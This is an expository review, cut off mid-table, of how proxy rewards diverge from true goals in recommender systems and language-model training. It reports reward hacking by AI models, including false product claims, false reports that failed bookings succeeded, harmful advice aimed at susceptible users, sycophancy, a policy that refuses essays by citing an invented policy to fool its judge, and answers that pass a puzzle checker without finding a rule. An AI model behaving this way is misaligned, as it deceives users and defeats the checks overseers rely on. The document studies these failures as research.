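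Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the top ten tweets from that ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

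Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones, and they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. In internal experiments at Twitter, the same ranking had made people spend more time on the platform.

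The study compared tweets at a single time, and the researchers did not assign people to use one feed or the other, so it doesn't show how either feed affects people over months. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The mismatch appeared in a survey taken on the same day, so the resolution delay could not have predicted it.

Stated preferences are not a perfect gold reward either. When Milli's team re-ranked the tweets by users' ratings, anger, partisanship and hostility all fell. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility toward their own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

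*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. In the model, users can have long sessions they barely value, and changes to a platform can keep raising engagement until users abruptly quit. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose opening an app is worth 2 units to a user because she sees news from friends. Each video she watches after that leaves her 0.5 units worse off, but there is a fixed chance that she gets drawn into another one.

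| Chance of watching another video | Average number of videos | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.5 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to resist, engagement rises steadily and each visit becomes less valuable to the user. She keeps opening the app as long as a visit is worth something to her, so retention stays perfect until the chance passes 80%, when she deletes the app. At 75%, she gets only a third of the value she got at 50%, but even a year of retention data would not show the loss.

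In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, more engagement can help or harm the user, depending on how the content changes. If the platform raised engagement by offering videos that the user was glad to have watched, longer visits would be worth more to her.

### Longer delays or weaker surrogates

No published study ranks tasks by resolution delay and compares how badly their proxies fail. The available comparisons suggest that the quality of the surrogate matters more than the delay. The clearest one keeps the outcome and the delay the same. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used 18-month revenue to judge policies for choosing which newspaper subscribers got discounts. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Policies based on the index improved on the newspaper's existing practice, but policies that maximized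 revenue over the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison between the index-based policy and one based on actual 18-month revenue had little statistical power, so the index may have been worse than waiting for the actual revenue.

An experiment at Meta also changed the surrogate but not the delay. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answer to a model that predicted whether a user would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, gave no significant improvement. When the company used predicted answers in its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), and reports of objectionable content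 fell by 1.36%. The researchers say these results do not establish any longer-term value for users. Because the question is about returning, a user who compulsively returns to videos she regrets could also honestly answer "very likely".

Comparisons between different delays don't support delay as a predictor either. Six quarters of data were enough to predict the effect of job training over nine years, whereas three weeks of watch time gave the wrong sign for an effect that was visible after three months. These settings are very different, so the comparison can't rule out that proxies generally get worse as delays get longer. That is plausible, because a longer delay leaves more time for the service, its users and the relationship between early and late outcomes to change.

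Delay has a clearer effect on how long a bad proxy stays in use. If a platform launches one change every two weeks and the true outcome takes six months to appear, it will launch 13 changes before it learns the result of the first. With a two-year delay, it will launch 52. Most of those changes will be improvements if the surrogate is good, but if it rewards clickbait, many could make the service worse before anyone finds out. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments, even on platforms that make nearly all their decisions from short ones.

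## Delayed outcomes in language-model training

Chatbot developers, like recommender platforms, often use early reactions in place of later results. A user can rate advice within seconds but may need weeks to find out whether it was good. Training on such ratings has produced reward hacking in experiments, and it may have contributed to a well-known failure in ChatGPT. But other models have learned successfully from events that took months to resolve.

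### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI gave two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and does not repeat that diagnosis. OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping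 sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights of two rewards can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, without changing when either reward arrives. Suppose the honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer totals 0.90 and the flattering one 0.68. If the weights are equal, the totals are 0.75 and 0.80.

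Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the favorable results from trial users. Those results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal as the new reward, so they were a poor check on whether that reward had done harm.

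This case can't establish that delay caused the problem, because OpenAI made several changes together and published no comparison in which only the timing of feedback differed. The company also says the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, two days after it finished the release. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may take much longer to appear, but a direct test for sycophancy could probably have caught this model before anyone used it.

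### Judging advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared immediate feedback with feedback given after a simulated outcome. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A language model with 70 billion parameters played the shopper. It asked about a feature it required, such as 8K screen resolution, and then either bought a product or bought nothing. It also provided the training labels by comparing pairs of conversations. For hindsight feedback, but not for immediate feedback, it learned whether the product met its requirement before making the comparison.

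The gold reward was the shopper's true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67. These are the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
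|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

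Liang and colleagues also asked 200 people to shop with chatbots based on an 8-billion-parameter model. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and buyers could then return the item.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
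|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate rating could not distinguish the good adviser from the bad one because the shopper had to predict how the purchase would turn out, and the chatbot's claims influenced that prediction. A simulated outcome depends on the product, so exaggeration no longer earns a reward. That explains why even the less accurate simulator helped. Some hacking is still possible because the chatbot influences what people buy. If a simulator consistently overrated one brand, training could favor recommending that brand.

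The experiment is limited evidence about delay because the task's resolution delay was the same in both versions. Hindsight feedback gave the evaluator more information, but training did not have to wait for a real purchase. The missing information already existed when the shopper made the choice, so an evaluator with the product list could have caught the false claims immediately. Delay is one reason evaluators lack information, but here the chatbot could mislead them mainly because the product details were hidden.

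Liang and colleagues derive a limit on the error from evaluating an interaction before all its consequences have occurred. Suppose each period's consequences count γ times as much as the previous period's, and the evaluator sees N periods after the interaction. The estimated difference in utility between two policies is then off by at most γ^(N+1) times the full range of possible utility. A short wait therefore guarantees a small error only when later consequences count for little. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 31% of the range after 10 periods and 0.5% after 50. If γ is 0.99, the limit is still 60% after 50 periods.

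### Ratings from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, the chatbot learned to say that a travel booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user could not see the error. In another, it learned to give harmful advice to users who rated such advice well and to behave normally with the rest, even when only 2% of users gave those ratings. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little.

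The experiments did not vary how long users waited before rating, so they can't show how much of the problem came from delay. Williams and colleagues list short-sighted ratings as one possible cause, along with users' liking for agreement and their inability to see everything the chatbot does. They also tried optimizing over as many as ten steps instead of one or two. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of longer horizons. All the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the ratings were unrealistic.

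If a chatbot harms only a few users, the harm may not show up even in a long-term outcome. Suppose bad advice lowers six-month retention from 80% to 40% among 2% of users. Overall retention falls by only 0.8 percentage points, which a small improvement for everyone else would hide.

### Learning from events that are already over

Nobody can check a forecast until the event has resolved, but a developer can ask a model about past events that it doesn't know about. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a date when it was still open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability p and received the reward

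−(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, with its sign reversed. On average, a forecaster earns the most by stating the true probability. The events had taken time to resolve, but the reward was available as soon as the model answered.

The same group extended the method to generated questions about news in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) and to risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). One test question in the latter came from a November 2024 filing and asked about events up to the end of June 2025. These are the results on questions from after the training period, where calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the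 events happened:

| Questions | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.199 | 0.089 → 0.067 |
| Generated news questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| Company risks | 0.238 → 0.198 | 0.142 → 0.029 |

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so some of the models started out barely better than that. The trained models were still far from perfect, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the first set. But long waits for the events to resolve did not prevent useful training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used about 2,100 questions to train a model that searches for its own evidence, and the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

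### Leaks and lucky guesses

Training on past events allows a different kind of hacking. If a misdated article reveals the outcome, a policy can earn reward by looking for such clues instead of forecasting. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, also warn that a model may have seen resolved questions in its original training text. To prevent this, *Future-as-Label* used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used another model to remove questions with leaked outcomes from the test set. They don't report doing this for the training set, but a policy that had learned only to exploit leaks should not have improved on the cleaned test set.

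Using only resolved questions can also bias the answers. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether different events will happen by December, and ten of the events have happened by March. A developer who collects resolved questions in March may find only those ten, all with the answer yes. A policy trained on them could learn to say yes to every question with a distant deadline.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin. The correct forecast, 50%, always receives a reward of −0.25. A forecast of 80% for heads scores −0.04 if the coin lands heads and −0.64 if it lands tails. It beats the correct forecast half the time, but its average reward is worse, at −0.34. Xu et al. add that rewarding one outcome can train a model to produce reasoning that rationalizes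 what happened.

The usual normalization of rewards can prevent luck from averaging out over many questions. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the policy produces two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast gets only 0.01 more reward. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast gets 0.19 more, so its reward is higher on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns both differences into the same signal, +1 for the forecast with more reward and −1 for the other. Since the overconfident forecast gets the +1 nine times out of ten, training favors it.

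Turtel and colleagues saw this pattern in the Polymarket study. With the usual normalization and no other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between languages. They therefore penalized such text. They also showed the model each question only once, because it learned the outcomes from repeated exposure. The overconfidence comes from random outcomes and the way the algorithm processes rewards, so it could also occur when results are immediate.

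*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes as a clear case of reward hacking a change in a model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better. After about 24,000 training steps, the model stopped reasoning and gave only a nine-token answer, and its reward recovered to about the earlier level. This was hacking only if the developer wanted the reasoning as well as correct predictions; otherwise, the model was doing the task with fewer tokens.

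### Calendar delay and training-loop delay

A forecast can have a long resolution delay, or calendar delay, even when training has no delay. The relevant delay in training is the time between the policy's output and its reward. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) delayed rewards until the forecast events had resolved. Each evening, three small models searched the web and forecast events due to resolve the next day. A day later, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the models. Over eight days, the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

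Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of questions because no answer was available at the scheduled time. They leave longer delays to future work. If a training loop updated the policy daily but waited six months for each reward, the policy would learn from answers it gave about 180 versions earlier. This delay would probably slow learning or make it unstable, but it would not by itself give the policy a false target.

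| Training | Calendar delay | Training-loop delay | Basis of the reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of past events | Up to months | None | Actual outcome | Rose |
| Forecasts of the next day's events | One day | One day | Actual outcome | Rose |
| Shopping advice, immediate feedback | Until the buyer tries the product | None | Shopper's expectations | Fell |
| Shopping advice, hindsight feedback | Until the buyer tries the product | None | Simulated outcome | Rose |

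None of these experiments links hacking to a delay between a model's output and its reward during training. The clearest hacking occurred when the reward arrived immediately but came from someone who did not yet know the outcome. A long wait for the outcome matters only indirectly, by making developers more likely to base rewards on such early judgments.

Forecasts can be scored on real outcomes without a substitute because a forecast doesn't affect the event. One election result can be used to score any number of new forecasts, including ones that a model makes years later. But the outcome of advice depends on what the adviser said. Records of people who followed one diet don't show what would have happened to them on a new diet proposed by the policy, so someone has to wait for the result, simulate it or use a substitute. Two tasks with the same outcome delay can therefore carry very different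 risks of hacking, depending on whether past outcomes can be used to score new outputs.

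## Which kinds of task degrade under reward models and AI judges

Most experiments so far have kept the task fixed and changed the reward or the feedback. To find out which kinds of task degrade, researchers have to apply the same training to several kinds. The few such comparisons don't support the simple prediction that tasks on which raters agree least degrade first, but those are also the tasks where a loss is hardest to detect.

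### One training recipe in four domains

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares clinical consultation, science questions, general dialogue and writing. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B in each domain for 300 steps, with three random seeds. The reward was again the weighted share of rubric criteria that an AI judge marked as met.

The researchers then evaluated the policies in two ways. First, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored responses to 200 new prompts per domain for what they call appropriateness. It judged whether a response dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. Second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna each compared about 300 pairs of responses per domain, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, without seeing a rubric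 or knowing which model wrote which response. The percentages below exclude ties and pairs for which the verdict changed with the order of the responses.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness (points) | DeepSeek preferred the untrained model | GPT preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical consultation | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
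| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in clinical consultation and the trained model in writing and dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna's preference in dialogue was narrow. In science, their verdicts were almost opposite.

The science result depends on how much weight a judge gives to completeness. Training made the answers more complete, but far more of them contained repeated or unhelpful material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, even though it gave that model lower marks for appropriateness on the same prompts. When judging whole answers, it apparently gave completeness more weight than the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. In dialogue, appropriateness also fell mainly because of redundant material, but both judges still preferred the trained model.

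The evidence of harm is strongest in clinical consultation, because the researchers kept a separate set of physician-written criteria out of training. Scores on those criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Scores on the kind of detailed rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen an improvement. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

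### Why easy criteria crowd out important ones

The researchers attribute this to the way the reward adds up criteria. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, one of which is to send the patient to an emergency department. Omitting that referral lowers the reward by 3.3% of the maximum. A reminder to drink water, if the rubric lists it, adds the same 3.3% and is much easier to produce. A policy that omits the referral but meets two such easy criteria therefore gets a higher reward than one that makes the referral and meets neither.

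One study tested what a judge's reward encourages by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are no larger than the judge's ordinary variation.

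Next, they changed how the reward combined the criteria without changing the wording. When a response had to meet all the criteria in a related group to earn any credit for them, the trained model scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0. When the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, the result was 36.7. Cutting response length by 42% raised the score only to 27.1. Adding up separate criteria therefore caused part of the harm, but even the better of the two alternatives recovered less than 40% of the loss.

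Mahmoud and colleagues, who had found a similar reversal in medicine, attributed it to faults that the rubrics didn't cover. One result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports this explanation. Adding a single criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised the score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the criteria did. The reward was still a sum of separate criteria. The two explanations are compatible, because a policy can collect easy points only if the rubric offers them and doesn't penalize the resulting clutter.

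Neither explanation fully accounts for the order of the four domains. In medicine, naming an item without analyzing it earned 32% as much reward as adding real but unrequested substance. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and naming alone earned no detectable reward in science or writing. This fits the large fall in medicine, but it doesn't explain why science fell more than dialogue. Unrequested substance raised the reward in all four domains, including writing, where appropriateness improved. The researchers do not explain this improvement.

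The rubrics also differed between domains. Science questions had an average of 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while questions in the other domains had 27 to 32, all with positive weights. Four domains are too few to tell whether the task or the number and weighting of its criteria made the difference.

### Medicine and science change places

Two other experiments compared medicine with science and got different results on which degrades more. Mahmoud and colleagues found larger declines in medicine when judges without a rubric rated whole answers on a seven-point scale. With the expensive training judge, quality fell by about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 in science, and with the cheap one it fell by 2.3 in medicine and 1.7 in science.

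The judges' reliability doesn't explain this gap, since the expensive judge agreed with the stronger panel equally often in both fields and the cheap judge agreed with it less often in science. But these are all AI judges, and human experts might agree to a different extent in the two fields.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with the same recipe in medicine and science, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the models' responses to a separate set of questions, using each question's rubric. The table compares the highest score Sonnet gave each model with the average it gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

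| Model size | Medicine, peak → late average | Science, peak → late average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 31.2 → 28.2 | 67.5 → 50.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 27.9 → 23.2 | 63.2 → 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 19.8 → 16.3 | 50.3 → 34.4 |

Scores fell more in science than in the other field at every size, both in points and as a share of the peak. Each judge cost the same in both fields, so price can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that, for the largest model, every science response late in training reached the length limit, so some answers may have been cut off before they met the later criteria.

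The length of training also affects the comparison. The largest model's science and medical scores peaked at about the same time, near steps 200 and 240, but the science score then fell much further. A study that stopped at step 300 would have missed most of that fall.

When degradation appears also depends on the measure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, repeated medical runs lost about 20 points on the physicians' criteria within the first 50 steps, whereas Yang's medical rubric score kept rising long after that. The experiments used different judges and settings, but the contrast suggests that a policy's answers can become less appropriate while its rubric score is still improving, even when a much stronger judge does the scoring.

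Yang and colleagues reduced the later decline by randomly leaving out 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each step. Omitting about half raised the largest model's average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, so how much performance degrades depends partly on how a developer uses the rubric.

### Creative writing that fools the gold judge

The gains in writing are harder to interpret, because a policy can also learn to exploit the judge that supplies the gold reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then used the smaller judges to reward policies trained on a broad mix of instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

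Judges that scored without first reasoning led to ordinary overoptimization. The policies reached the highest possible proxy reward while the gold score fell. Policies trained with judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning appeared to succeed. Their gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then rapidly after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on becoming successful, it claimed that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy to justify it. All 100 examples they inspected followed this strategy. The researchers had already designed the gold judge's instructions to resist such tricks, and further changes did not stop the judge from giving high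 scores.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, between DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on them and 90.8% in creative writing, so harder tasks may not offer protection. The second policy added invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

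This failure doesn't meet the definition of overoptimization, because the gold reward went up, but that reward had stopped tracking quality. In clinical consultation, researchers could detect the harm with physician-written criteria that were not used in training. In creative writing, they often have only another language model to judge quality, and it may share the training judge's weaknesses. The absence of a measured decline is therefore weaker evidence of safety in creative writing than in medicine.

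The writing gains in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may still be real. Its policies trained for only 300 steps, two judges from different families agreed almost unanimously, and the results show no sign of fake refusals. Liu and colleagues also found that their Qwen-based policies did not match the Llama policy's benchmark scores. But two judges can favor the same flaws, and neither result includes ratings from human readers. The experiment by Raychev and colleagues on Reddit stories shows at least that creative writing can degrade, since their policy's gold rating rose and then fell sharply.

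### Length as a shared preference

Long answers were an early example of a feature that raters and judges tend to reward across many tasks. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. To find how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, they grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the increase came from a shift toward longer answers.

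| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Reward model's accuracy | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long answers to questions | Human raters | 61.5% | 2% |
| Stack, technical questions | Website votes | 70% | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations | Generated by a language model | 80% | 27% |

The reward model's accuracy roughly indicates how consistent the preferences are. Reliance on length was greatest for the dataset with the lowest accuracy, as the agreement hypothesis predicts, but the other two datasets are in the reverse of the predicted order. The Stack result may also be misleading, because the starting model's answers to technical questions were already close to the length limit, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

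Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting models to the starting models 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. They preferred normally trained models to the starting models at similar rates of 58%, 58% and 63%. The annotators were language models that may favor long answers, so this doesn't show that people would have had the same preferences.

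The preference for length was difficult to remove without losing accuracy. When the WebGPT data was balanced so that the preferred answer was equally likely to be longer or shorter, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On this dataset, the reward model had apparently learned little besides length.

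Developers later turned to rubrics partly because a reward based on separate criteria seemed less vulnerable to length and style. Responses still grew longer in the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from an average of about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Limiting length did little to restore appropriateness in those runs, so the added length was probably more a result of the model satisfying easy criteria than the cause of the decline.

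### Sycophancy by type of question

Raters can also share a preference for responses that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and used these features to predict the human preference. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. It made a response a few percentage points more likely to be preferred, all else being equal. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, so raters were not simply rewarding flattery.

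According to Sharma and colleagues, earlier demonstrations by Perez and colleagues (2022) and others mostly involved users who stated their own views. Sharma's team tested five AI assistants on more varied tasks:

- Feedback: whether the assistant praised a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user said they liked it.
- Challenges: whether it abandoned a correct answer when the user asked if it was sure.
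- Answers: whether it changed an answer to fit the user's suggestion.
- Mimicry: whether it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

The assistants showed all four types. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. Most of the challenge and answer tests used questions with known correct answers, so the behavior was not limited to matters of taste.

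As Sharma and colleagues optimized responses more strongly against the preference model behind Claude 2, through selection or training, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. In a separate analysis of a model from Perez and colleagues, feedback and answer sycophancy rose during training, but mimicry, in which the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, showed no clear trend. The contrast between feedback and mimicry fits the hypothesis that low rater agreement predicts reward hacking, because the quality of a poem is a matter of taste and its authorship is a matter of fact. The rise in answer sycophancy does not fit, because those questions also had factual answers.

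Later work showed that whether optimization increases or decreases sycophancy can depend on the reward model. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that best-of-n selection with another reward model, Starling-RM, made feedback less sycophantic as n increased. Reinforcement learning against Starling-RM increased sycophancy only slightly. Ranking question types by rater agreement could not have predicted opposite results for the same type of question.

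### Losses on tasks outside the training

Preference training can also harm tasks that it never rewards. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports such losses on standard benchmarks. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and DROP asks questions about a passage that often require arithmetic. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when it saw no worked examples:

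| Model | HellaSwag | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the starting point | 78.1 | 27.5 |
| Trained on human demonstrations | 75.3 | 15.8 |
| Then trained by reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 13.1 |
| Reinforcement learning mixed with GPT-3's original kind of training | 80.7 | 15.2 |

HellaSwag and DROP have answer keys, so they are among the easiest tasks to check, but the model's DROP score still fell by about half. Most of that loss occurred while the model was learning to imitate demonstrations, before it had optimized any reward. Mixing in pretraining more than restored the HellaSwag score but hardly improved the DROP score. In a smaller model, doubling the length of training pushed scores on DROP and another reading benchmark slightly below GPT-3's.

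We can learn little about reward hacking from these losses, because the model was rewarded for a different task. But they can easily distort a comparison of task categories. If a developer trains a model on conversations and then tests it on conversations and arithmetic, its arithmetic score may fall only because it practiced something else.

More recent results are mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical training with the usual rubric reward lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 62.6, but hardly changed the 8-billion-parameter model's score. Science training raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by 3.6 and 6.9 points. The largest loss again came from imitation, with fine-tuning on sample responses lowering the larger model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12.0 points.

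### Ranking the categories

The four-domain comparison lets readers set observed degradation beside rater agreement, checking cost and outcome delay, although most of the values for these three measures are judgments. Every cell based on judgment is marked as such.

| Category | Rater agreement | Cost of a full check | Delay until the true outcome | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
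| Clinical consultation | Moderate: physicians score 0.65 against one another, where 1 is perfect | High (judgment) | Days to years (judgment) | −28.9 |
| Science | Fairly high (judgment) | Fairly high (judgment) | None if the answer is already known (judgment) | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | About 66% between annotators in the study by Dubois and colleagues; that this is typical of dialogue is a judgment | Low (judgment) | Minutes to weeks (judgment) | −7.1 |
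| Writing | Low (judgment) | Moderate (judgment) | Minutes, for a reader's reaction (judgment) | +16.0 |

Even the measured agreement figures are rough. Within medicine, agreement scores between physicians ranged from 0.57 for complex responses to 0.74 for tasks involving health data. The 0.65 and the 66% are also on different scales, and placing dialogue below medicine is a judgment too.

If rater agreement predicted degradation, writing would degrade most, followed by dialogue, medicine and science. The observed order, from most to least degraded, is medicine, science, dialogue and writing, which gives a rank correlation of −0.8. The correlation is 0.8 for checking cost and 0.4 for delay. But with four categories, 4 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a result this high would occur by chance one time in six. Swapping medicine and science, as Yang's results would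 suggest, lowers the correlation for checking cost to 0.6. It is also easy to rate a category's checking cost as high after learning that the category degraded.

The poor result for agreement is no more secure, because writing has both the lowest agreement and the least trustworthy gold measure. If the judge overrated the trained policy's writing by 28 points, the true change would be −12, writing would move from last place to second, and the correlation with agreement would rise from −0.8 to zero. An error of that size is possible, since in clinical consultation the same judge scored the same policy about 5 points higher than the untrained model on one set of criteria and 28 points lower on another.

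## Reward hacking in tasks with fast, exact checks

Some of the best-documented reward hacking comes from programming, logic puzzles and automatically scored computer tasks. If the three measures predicted reward hacking, these tasks should be among the safest, because running the same tests twice nearly always gives the same result, a run costs little, and the result arrives within seconds or minutes.

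### Listing names in place of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Many rules, written in different ways, can be correct, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains and accepts it if every train gets the right label.

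A model can therefore pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one, without finding any rule. Some answers looked like rules but identified the eastbound trains by the names of individual cars. To detect both kinds of answer, the researchers also ran each one on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name. A real rule still works on the copy because the colors and other attributes are the same, but an answer that relies on the old names fails.

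These are the results for some of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column adds the other two.

| Model | Found a valid rule | Passed only by using names | Score with the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
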